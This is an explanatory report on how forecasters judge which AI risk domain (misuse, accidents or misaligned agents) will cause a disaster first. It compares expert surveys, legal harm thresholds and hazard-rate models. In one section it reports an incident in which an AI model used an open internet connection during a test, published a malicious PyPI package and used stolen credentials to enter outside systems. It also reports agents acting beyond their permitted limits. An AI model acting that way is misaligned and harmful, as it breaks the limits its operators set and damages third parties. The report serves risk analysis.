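# Factors that determine which AI risk domain produces harm first

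## What it means for one AI risk to cause harm first

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a serious disaster in several ways. Criminals could use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers. Software that helps run a power grid could make an error that nobody catches in time. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could take destructive steps that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Forecasters, governments and AI companies try to judge which of these will happen soonest, because money and attention are limited and precautions against one kind of harm often do little against another. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave a similar reason in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for asking 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks.

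People differ in how they sort AI risks and in what they mean by "first", so a reader has to know both before comparing their answers.

### Misuse, accident and misaligned AI

One way to sort AI harms is by who, if anyone, intended them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts them this way because the remedies differ. For example, a developer can block a malicious user, but this doesn't stop an AI system from causing harm deliberately or through carelessness.

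Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. A typical case is a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking a water utility. Shah and colleagues also require that the user act against the developer's wishes. Without that condition, the definition also covers a government that uses AI to kill people with the developer's full knowledge, and a forecaster of which harm comes first has no reason to exclude such cases.

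An accident is harm from an AI error, or from people relying on AI wrongly, where neither the person nor the system had a harmful aim. Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes. In their example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

A misaligned AI pursues something its developer and user did not intend. Autonomous misaligned harm is harm that such an AI causes by its own actions, without a person who wanted that harm. Anthropic published an example involving its model Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026. In a security exercise, the model had to retrieve hidden text from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most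 Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The same case shows that an accident can be hard to distinguish from misaligned harm. In July, Anthropic had described this incident and two others as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. The company then reran Mythos 5 from points inside the original transcript, editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behavior misaligned. The company changed its view of how the model had handled the evidence, although the damage was the same in both accounts.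 Outsiders will rarely be able to run such a test.

Harm can also come from many people, companies and AI systems acting on one another. Shah and colleagues call these structural risks and define them as harms that changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them systemic risks and discusses job losses and people's weakening ability to make their own decisions. Such harms build up gradually, so it is hard to say when one has happened. They therefore play a smaller part in the question of which harm comes first, whatever their importance.

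Other authors divide the risk domains differently, so two rankings can look comparable when they aren't. Bengio and colleagues put unreliable systems and loss of control together under "malfunctions", so a finding that malicious use comes before malfunctions would place it ahead of accidents as well as misaligned AI. *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety center CeSIA, classifies harm from several AIs interacting as misalignment. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, "weapons and cyberattacks" requires a human to use the AI, while "dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, so the gap between those two entries doesn't measure misuse against misaligned AI.

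### The candidate domains

A risk domain is a class of ways AI could cause harm. Eight domains come up repeatedly in discussions of which will cause harm first.

In a cyberattack, someone uses AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or run an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already do this. In a biological attack, AI would help a person obtain, make or release a pathogen. Several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards here are measures by the provider that block or detect harmful use, such as refusing to answer, monitoring or restricting access.

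The next domains are those in which AI does ordinary work and may do it badly. Errors in infrastructure and control software could interrupt power, water or communications. Militaries use AI for surveillance, target selection and autonomous weapons. In transport, automated driving or control software could cause a crash. Finance is exposed to both fraud and failures of automated systems. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security.

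Consumer chatbots can give dangerous advice or encourage an unhealthy dependence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. The last domain is autonomous agents, which act for long stretches without a person checking each step. This leaves less opportunity to intervene before a failure does damage.

Harms in the same domain can be intended or unintended. A city could lose power because a hacker used AI to get into the control room, because an agent overloaded a line by mistake, or because an agent worked around its operators' limits to finish its task. The domains also overlap. The PyPI incident was a cyberattack by its method but an autonomous-agent incident by its origin, so careful forecasters could classify it differently.

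### Three readings of "first"

"First" can mean the first domain to do any harm at all, the first to exceed a harm threshold (a number of deaths or an amount of damage at which an event counts as a disaster), or the first in which the public recognizes a harm as caused by AI. Within a single domain, the earliest harm cannot come later than the earliest disaster, because a disaster is also a harm, and nobody can correctly recognize a harm before it has occurred. Which of two domains comes first can depend on the meaning used, because one domain can produce its first small harm years before the other does and its first disaster years after.

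If any harm counts, much of the question is already settled. Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud hurt people daily. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident broadly enough to include all of these. Its definition, as reproduced by beSpacific, covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. By that standard, the domains that cause harm first are those with many users and everyday contact with the public. Knowing this does little to help a planner predict where a disaster will come from, which is presumably why the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines incidents, serious incidents and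 disasters separately and distinguishes actual from potential harm.

News reports often blur the distinction between incidents and harm. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a press report about incidents involving agents from OpenAI and other companies. Most of these incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Counting all of them would place autonomous agents among the early domains, but the number that caused harm is smaller and unknown. These incidents also do not show that agents have come close to causing a disaster.

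Recognition depends on establishing who or what caused an event and whether AI was a cause. Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026), an opinion article, argues that armed forces' reliance on AI for surveillance and targeting is already causing deaths. If that is right, military AI is among the first domains to cause harm and may also have passed some thresholds. The public may still not regard those deaths as an AI disaster, because software that suggests a target is only one step between a decision to attack and a death.

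Even developers can be slow to recognize what their own systems have done. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review found three incidents but missed a fourth from January 2026, which Anthropic identified in August.

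Chatbot harms are early and visible, but they mostly affect people one at a time, so chatbots could hurt a great many users without any single event that a forecaster would count as a disaster. Biological attacks could show the opposite pattern. They don't produce a steady stream of small public harms, as chatbots and fraud do, so they seem to come late if any harm counts. Yet a single successful release of a contagious pathogen might pass every threshold in use.

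### The thresholds in use

Most serious forecasts use the threshold reading, because it lets someone check later whether the event occurred, but they disagree on the threshold. Three sources that use different thresholds are SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 to regulate the largest AI developers; the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, skilled generalist forecasters and the public; and the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a Delphi study in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

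| Threshold | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident, and only certain conduct by a very large model |
| LEAP panel | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | An AI-driven event before the end of 2050 |
| MIT Delphi study, "catastrophic" level | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion | Civilization-scale harm to democracy, privacy and the like also qualifies; period 2025 to 2030 |

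An AI-driven accident that killed 60 people would satisfy the LEAP question as stated in Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. On the Delphi study's five-level scale, which MIT FutureTech gives in full, the same accident would reach only the middle level, "substantial", which covers 1 to 99 casualties. The next level extends to a million deaths. The scale also omits financial losses between $10 billion, where the fourth level ends, and $100 billion, where the fifth begins.

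Dividing each sum of money by the matching number of people gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured for SB 53, $2 billion per death for LEAP, and $100,000 per death for the Delphi study. A cyberattack that killed nobody and caused $5 billion in property damage could therefore meet SB 53's threshold but fall far short of LEAP's. The crash of one airliner could meet LEAP's threshold but fall far below the top of the Delphi scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that the kinds of harm within a level may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had quite different disasters in mind when they gave their estimates. The choice of threshold can therefore change which domain comes out first, even among people who agree on all the facts.

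SB 53 does not cover every incident that reaches its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the incident must involve a "frontier" model, one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. The definition would therefore appear to exclude a city blackout caused by an error in control software, a lawful American airstrike, and an intrusion in which human hackers steered the model throughout. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that New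 York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

Other thresholds restrict the cause or require much greater harm. A forecasting question that appears alongside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) requires an AI malfunction that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, which rules out misuse. LEAP also asks about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and CeSIA uses roughly the same share to define a global catastrophe. Shah and colleagues consider only harm severe enough to "significantly harm humanity". They expect mistakes to cause such harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, partly, they say, because the threshold is so high. Their judgment therefore gives no reason to expect that accidents will be late to reach a threshold of 50 deaths.

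There is no agreement even on what to call the event when the risk is misaligned AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found that some require humans to have no clear path back to control, while others do not. They propose three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The PyPI incident looks like a deviation. People who agree on what happened there may still disagree about whether loss of control has ever occurred, because they define it differently.

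### The factors behind a forecast

Once a forecaster has chosen a reading and a threshold, a handful of factors largely determine which domain produces harm first. Barriers to entry are the skills, materials, money and access that a person needs to cause harm in a domain. Misuse also depends on how many people and groups want to cause that harm and would try to. Speed of feedback is how quickly an attacker or defender can find out whether an attempt worked and adjust the next one.

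The speed of damage determines how much harm occurs before people can respond. Scale of deployment is the number of AI systems used in a domain and how much depends on them. Existing defenses range from safeguards on the models to older protections such as software updates, safety testing and regulation. Ease of detection and attribution determines whether anyone notices the harm and can show that AI helped cause it.

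## What forecasters expect to come first

Forecasters usually publish probabilities rather than judgments on each of these factors, so readers have to infer the order of events. Of the two largest recent exercises, the ninth wave of the LEAP panel and the MIT Delphi study, only LEAP comes close to a direct forecast of which domain will produce a disaster first.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, put its ninth set of questions to the panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry professionals, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 "superforecasters", people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments.

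The institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The superforecasters' higher estimate is a little surprising because, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists assessing long-range risks have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. That pattern may not have appeared here because fifty deaths is not an extreme outcome.

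Both groups also estimated when the event would come, assuming it happens at all. They gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by each group's probability that the event happens gives overall forecasts of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for the experts, and 18% and 35% for the superforecasters. These products are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same person.

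The panel most commonly expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Transport accidents and people deliberately weaponizing AI ranked lower. People may still consider a low-ranked danger severe. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, almost all the AI leaders its reporters asked in private named a killer pathogen as their greatest worry, but the article calls that scenario unlikely.

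This ranking is useful because it compares causes of the same kind of event at the same threshold. It doesn't show that misuse comes first, because the leading group and the lower tier each include both an accident and an attack. Military systems could fall into either category, since a strike that kills the people its commander meant to kill is misuse in the sense used here, but a system that picks the wrong target has caused an accident. The institute's summary doesn't give a percentage for each cause, so readers can't add up the misuse causes and compare the total with that for accidents.

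The ranking does not list misaligned AI separately. This is only weak evidence that forecasters expect it to cause harm late, because an agent that shut down a water plant against its operators' wishes could count as an infrastructure error, and one that broke into a hospital's computers could count as a cyberattack. The question also covers a long period, so the top-ranked cause may not be the one forecasters expect first. Infrastructure errors might lead because forecasters expect AI to run much of the power grid in the 2040s, even if cyberattacks are the likelier cause of a disaster before 2030.

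The panel's cybercrime forecasts suggest that theft alone is unlikely to make a cyberattack qualify. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with a one-in-four chance in the rapid case that losses reach $93 billion or more. Even a full year of losses reported to the FBI would therefore probably fall short of the $100 billion that LEAP requires from one event. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception to drive the increase, and that kind of fraud consists of many separate thefts. A cyberattack would more likely meet the threshold by killing people, for example by disabling hospitals or a utility, or by causing an outage with very wide economic effects. The panel's two leading causes would then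 both involve the failure of systems that people depend on, and would differ in whether someone intended the failure.

The panel thinks an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population is far less likely. The median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if progress is slow, and at 1% and 5% if it is rapid. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything on this scale could happen. If they are right, the domains are not independent, because the first disaster would change the precautions against later ones.

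Governments may also act before any disaster. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.

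### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran their study in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. They took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The list runs from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and misalignment. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

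For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. If several kinds of harm were possible, they were supposed to use the highest level, according to the instructions MIT FutureTech reproduces. Every expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take practical and cost-effective ones. The researchers deliberately left the second scenario vague, and concede that experts may have imagined different policies.

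The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The table shows the average probability for five of them.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

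The 17% for misalignment is the sum of the mitigated figure and the 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. With mitigation, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

Misalignment's estimated probability of catastrophe is well above that of false information and about level with that of competitive dynamics. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless listed false information fifth, at 12.8%, and left misalignment out, because Saeri and colleagues had chosen the five risks by average severity across the whole scale. Axios also described the leading figures as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, although a loss of $100 billion with no deaths would also count as a catastrophe.

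The study's closest comparison of misuse with misaligned AI is therefore 21% for weapons and cyberattacks against about 17% for misalignment. The gap is small, and the misalignment figure falls within the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%). Mitigation cuts both risks by a little under half and leaves them in the same order. At most, the study slightly supports the view that misuse is the more likely source of a catastrophe by 2030.

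The categories overlap a good deal, which weakens even this comparison. "Dangerous capabilities" mixes misuse with misalignment and failure, so its 21.5% can't be assigned to any one of them. The definition of misalignment also includes an AI that uses dangerous capabilities to reach its own goals, so one disaster could count under both headings. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines malware with pathogens, and national weapons programs with lone users of ordinary AI tools. Its probability therefore can't be used to judge whether a cyberattack or a biological attack is more likely. "Competitive dynamics" describes a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which is hardly a type of disaster, and any harm those systems caused would also belong in another category.

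For the same reason, adding up the probabilities doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the categories were mostly different descriptions of the same events, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they think catastrophes would probably be correlated.

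The study also doesn't establish the order in which harms would occur, because each probability covers the whole period to 2030. A harm with a 21% probability concentrated in 2030 would probably come after one with a 17% probability spread evenly over the five years. If the two risks were instead independent and constant over time, harm from weapons and cyberattacks would come before harm from misalignment in only about 56% of the cases in which at least one occurred.

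Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years, without specifying a level of harm. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

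### Comparing the two panels

The two panels disagree about how likely a disaster is. LEAP's experts put the chance of any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a single risk a higher probability than that, by an earlier date and at a severity level that requires far more deaths. The estimates differ partly because the Delphi experts could count damage to democracy or privacy and losses that built up over five years, while LEAP required one event.

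The choice of forecasters probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and asked them about the fields they may worry about most. They could still be good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, and found that domain experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But accuracy on questions that resolve within three years is only a modest guide to accuracy about rare disasters.

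Both surveys closed before July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. During the Delphi rounds, one expert said AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals, and others thought misalignment was implausible with current designs. Some of these experts might answer differently now, so both sets of forecasts may be out of date on misaligned AI.

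### Earlier forecasts

In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various calamities would each directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave war 23%, a natural pandemic 22%, AI 10% and biological weapons 2.2%. The categories overlap, so deaths from an AI-designed pathogen released by terrorists would count under both AI and biological weapons.

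Because of this overlap, a consistent forecaster who gives AI 10% and biological weapons 2.2% can attribute at most 2.2 points of the AI figure to biological weapons. The limit is only approximate here, because six people gave a figure for AI and only three gave one for biological weapons. It still suggests that, in 2024, these forecasters expected most AI-related mass death to come from something other than biological weapons.

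Forecasters' estimates of the chance of a million deaths from AI ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster who explained their calculation put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%. They put the chance of a million deaths at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it, which gives 40% overall. The 70% included wars fought with AI as well as misuse and AI takeover, so even this detailed answer doesn't separate misuse from misaligned AI.

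Other early forecasts come from the forecasting site Metaculus, where dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) posted a question about an AI-caused infrastructure disaster before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance and it didn't happen, as expected, so we can't infer much about their skill. One Samotsvety member cited a Metaculus forecast of a 25% chance that AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032. It's unclear from the member's comment whether misuse counted, so the forecast doesn't help us judge whether attacks or accidents will come first.

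How answers are combined can also change a forecast a lot. The six Samotsvety answers on AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group converted them to odds and took the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of the highest answers and gives just under 10%. The median is 13% and the average is 17%. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports averages, so some of the gap between those two panels may come from this difference in method.

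## How the factors combine into an order

To compare domains, a forecaster has to combine each domain's factors into one number. Recent models of AI misuse start with expected harm, the average damage a domain would do in a year. Unlike expected harm, the hazard rate shows which domain will have a disaster first, and it can be calculated from much the same inputs.

### Expected harm

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities for each route an attacker could take:

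expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. AI could raise any of the first three numbers. Anterola and colleagues model cybercrime by assuming that AI adds attempts and helps all but the most advanced attackers succeed more often, but leaves the harm per success unchanged. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Many of the inputs are their own rough judgments, and they leave out AI's help to defenders. They give no total for biological attacks, because too few sophisticated ones have occurred to estimate a yearly number of attempts or a typical death toll.

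Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for producing such estimates:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists gave 560 combinations for cyberattacks, which the researchers cut to a small set by looking at past incidents and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each required step, and the damage from a success.
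3. Estimate all of these without AI, using historical records where they exist.
4. Pick measurements of AI capability that bear on each quantity. In practice these are benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if a particular benchmark task were the hardest one a model could reliably solve. The difference from step 3 is the uplift.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the result and repeats this many times, which gives a range of yearly damage instead of a single figure.

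The researchers separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes because AI can increase the first by tempting new people to try and the second by letting existing criminals work faster. To check whether expert review catches bad estimates, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test used only one reviewer, in the domain with the best data.

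Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, though they expect it to also work for biological weapons and loss of control. Step 3 is harder to apply to misaligned AI, because without AI there are no such disasters to count. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus in the field on what the state of the art is.

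### From expected harm to a hazard rate

Expected harm adds small events to large ones, so two domains with the same total can differ greatly in how soon they produce a disaster. Suppose fraudsters succeed 10,000 times a year and steal $100,000 each time, while another kind of attack succeeds once a century and does $100 billion in damage. Both have an expected harm of $1 billion a year, but the fraud will never produce a single $100 billion loss.

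The cybercrime estimate has this problem. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. Anterola and colleagues point out that most of the total comes from small events, each far smaller than a single-incident catastrophe. They also caution that this split follows from their modeling choices and isn't an independent finding.

The remedy is to replace the harm per success with the chance that a success exceeds the harm threshold:

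hazard rate = attempts per year × chance of success × chance that a success exceeds the threshold

The result is the expected number of disasters per year. A rate of 0.05 means one every 20 years on average if nothing changes. The last term is often the hardest to estimate, because damage can have a heavy tail and the events that matter are rare. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total in such cases and recommend modeling extreme events separately.

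Most of the factors affect more than one term. Lower barriers to entry let more people try and help each of them succeed, whereas the number of people who want to cause harm affects only the number of attempts. Quick feedback lets an attacker try again sooner and learn from failures, so the chance of success can grow from year to year. If damage spreads faster than people can respond, the harm from a successful attempt is more likely to exceed the threshold. Defenses can reduce any of the terms. Banning accounts reduces attempts, patching software makes them less likely to succeed, and backup generators limit the damage.

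Detection and attribution mostly affect the rate indirectly, for instance by deterring attackers who expect to be caught. But if "first" means the first disaster the public recognizes as caused by AI, the formula needs a fourth term for the chance of recognition.

The same formula applies to accidents if "attempts" is replaced with "uses" and "success" with "serious error". The scale of deployment then affects the hazard rate as the number of motivated attackers does for misuse, so even a very reliable system can have a high hazard rate. If software makes 500 million control decisions a year and gets one in a million badly wrong, it makes 500 serious errors a year, any of which might be the disaster.

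For misaligned AI, the middle term has two parts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) multiplies the chance that an agent tries something outside its permitted limits by the chance that its surroundings let the action take effect. In 20 of the 22 incidents from 2025 and 2026 that Bouke reviewed, the surroundings allowed this. Better isolation or tighter permissions can therefore lower the rate even if the agents behave the same way.

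Counting uses can also mislead, because some uses are much riskier than others. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated outside their limits about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. A forecaster would want to know how often agents get stuck, as well as how often people run them.

### The race between domains

Once each domain has a hazard rate, the question of which comes first becomes a race. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, and they developed much of the theory to study causes of death. If the rates are constant and the domains are independent, the answer is simple:

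chance that a domain is first = its hazard rate ÷ the sum of all the hazard rates

In any short period, each domain's chance of producing a disaster is proportional to its rate. If a disaster occurs in that period, the chance that it came from a given domain is that domain's share of the total rate. This share is the same in every period, so it is also the domain's chance of producing the first disaster.

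The table applies this to four domains. All the inputs are invented and serve only to show how very different activities can lead to comparable rates.

| Domain | Attempts or uses per year | Chance of success or serious failure | Chance of exceeding the threshold | Hazard rate per year | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 6,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 48% |
| Infrastructure accident | 500 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 40% |
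| Biological attack | 2 | 1% | 1 in 4 | 0.005 | 4% |
| Misaligned agents | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% |

The rates add up to 0.125 disasters a year, or one every eight years on average. The median wait is shorter, about 5.5 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.125), because a few very long waits pull up the average.

In this example, a cyberattack is the most likely first disaster, but its probability is slightly below 50%. Misuse as a whole has a 52% chance of being first, against 40% for accidents. Two forecasters using the same numbers could therefore say "misuse comes first" and "probably not a cyberattack" without disagreeing.

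A domain that is unlikely to produce harm first can also have a larger chance of producing it at some point. The biological rate of 0.005 per year gives a 4% chance of being first, but about a 12% chance of at least one biological disaster within 25 years. The 12% comes from a conversion that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses for AI catastrophes. Adding up the hazard over a period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−H). Here H is 25 × 0.005, or 0.125.

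A forecaster can also reverse the conversion to get rates from published probabilities. The 56% derived earlier from the MIT Delphi study comes from this step. The cumulative hazards are 0.236 for weapons and cyberattacks and 0.186 for misalignment, and the first is 56% of their sum.

A deadline lowers each domain's probability of causing the first disaster but doesn't change their order. In the four-domain example, the chance of any disaster within four years is 39%, so the chance that a cyberattack causes the first disaster within that time is 48% of 39%, or about 19%.

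The invented total rate of 0.125 is roughly three to four times what the LEAP experts' forecast of about 16% by 2031 implies. Dividing all four rates by three would lengthen the median wait to almost 17 years without changing any domain's chance of being first. People can therefore disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and still agree on the order.

### When one rate grows faster than the others

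Constant rates are a poor assumption for AI. Suppose that the rate for misaligned agents starts at 0.01 and doubles every year, while the other three stay fixed at a combined 0.115. The rate after t years is then 0.01 × 2^t, and the chance that misaligned agents come first is

∫ 0.01 × 2^t × S(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to infinity,

where S(t) = exp[−0.115t − 0.01(2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2].

S(t) is the chance that no domain has produced a disaster by time t. The same conversion as before gives S(t), with the cumulative hazard of all four domains in the exponent. Multiplying S(t) by the misaligned rate gives the chance, per unit of time, that the first disaster happens at time t and comes from misaligned agents. The integral adds this up over every time at which the first disaster could happen.

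If the risk from misaligned agents grows, their chance of causing the first disaster is about 55%, up from 8% with a constant rate. Cyberattack's chance falls from 48% to about 24%, and the median wait for the first disaster shortens from 5.5 years to about 4.1. The risk from misaligned agents overtakes the risk from cyberattack after roughly 2.6 years, and that from the other three domains combined after 3.5. There is a 57% chance that no disaster happens in those 3.5 years, so the faster-growing risk often has time to catch up.

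Growth in a domain's rate matters less if the first disaster is likely to come soon. If all four starting rates are ten times as high and only the rate for misaligned agents still doubles every year, misaligned agents have only about a 14% chance of being first, because one of the other domains will probably produce a disaster within months. With the original starting rates and a doubling every two years, their chance is about 38%.

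If the rates are constant, the timing of the first disaster gives no information about which domain caused it, as the textbook chapter *Exponential Distributions* explains. With the yearly doubling, however, misaligned agents have about a 15% chance of being responsible for a first disaster that comes within two years, and about a 67% chance if it comes later. So two forecasters could disagree about which domain will cause the first disaster just because one expects a longer wait.

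The doubling, like the starting rates, is invented, but some published scenarios contain much higher rates. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control during an 18-month period of very fast AI progress. That is an average hazard rate of about 0.9 per year, which the misaligned rate in the example above takes about six and a half years to reach. Many forecasters would reject both figures, and their disagreement about growth could affect the order more than any disagreement about how dangerous today's agents are.

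The pace of AI development may affect the order. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how much capability increases. A pause would remove the second danger while it lasted, but not the first. It would probably slow the growth of the misaligned rate, while accidents and attacks involving models already in use would continue much as before. Misuse and accidents would then be more likely to come first.

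### Why the domains are not independent

So far only one rate has grown, but more capable models would probably also help hackers and would-be bioterrorists, and companies would give those models more work, with more chances to make mistakes. If all four rates doubled every year, the shares would stay at 48%, 40%, 4% and 8%, and the median wait would fall to about 2.3 years. A common increase brings the first disaster forward without changing which domain is likely to cause it, so a forecaster needs to know which rates grow faster than the others to predict the order.

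Shared causes also distort the estimate for a single domain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a very capable model will be freely available next year. If it is, attackers make 100 attempts with a 10% chance of success each. If it isn't, they make 10 attempts with a 1% chance each. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance gives about three expected successes, but the correct figure is about five, because the attempts and the chance of success rise together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. They also warn that if tests fail to bring out what a model can do, all risk estimates based on those tests will be too low.

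The same difficulty arises among copies of one AI system. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of escaping its limits and they fail independently, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. But agents that run on the same model may fail in the same situations. Bouke shows that without independence, the chance of at least one escape could be anywhere from one agent's chance to the sum of all the agents' chances, here 0.1% to 100%.

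A disaster in one domain would also change the risks in the others. Governments might restrict access to capable models after a large cyberattack, which would make biological attacks harder too, or the attack might inspire imitators. The original rates are therefore a bad guide to which domain comes second. Smaller incidents can also change the rates before the first disaster, as some LEAP forecasters expected. An agent that broke into a utility and cut off the power would cause a disaster in two domains at once, so neither would come first.

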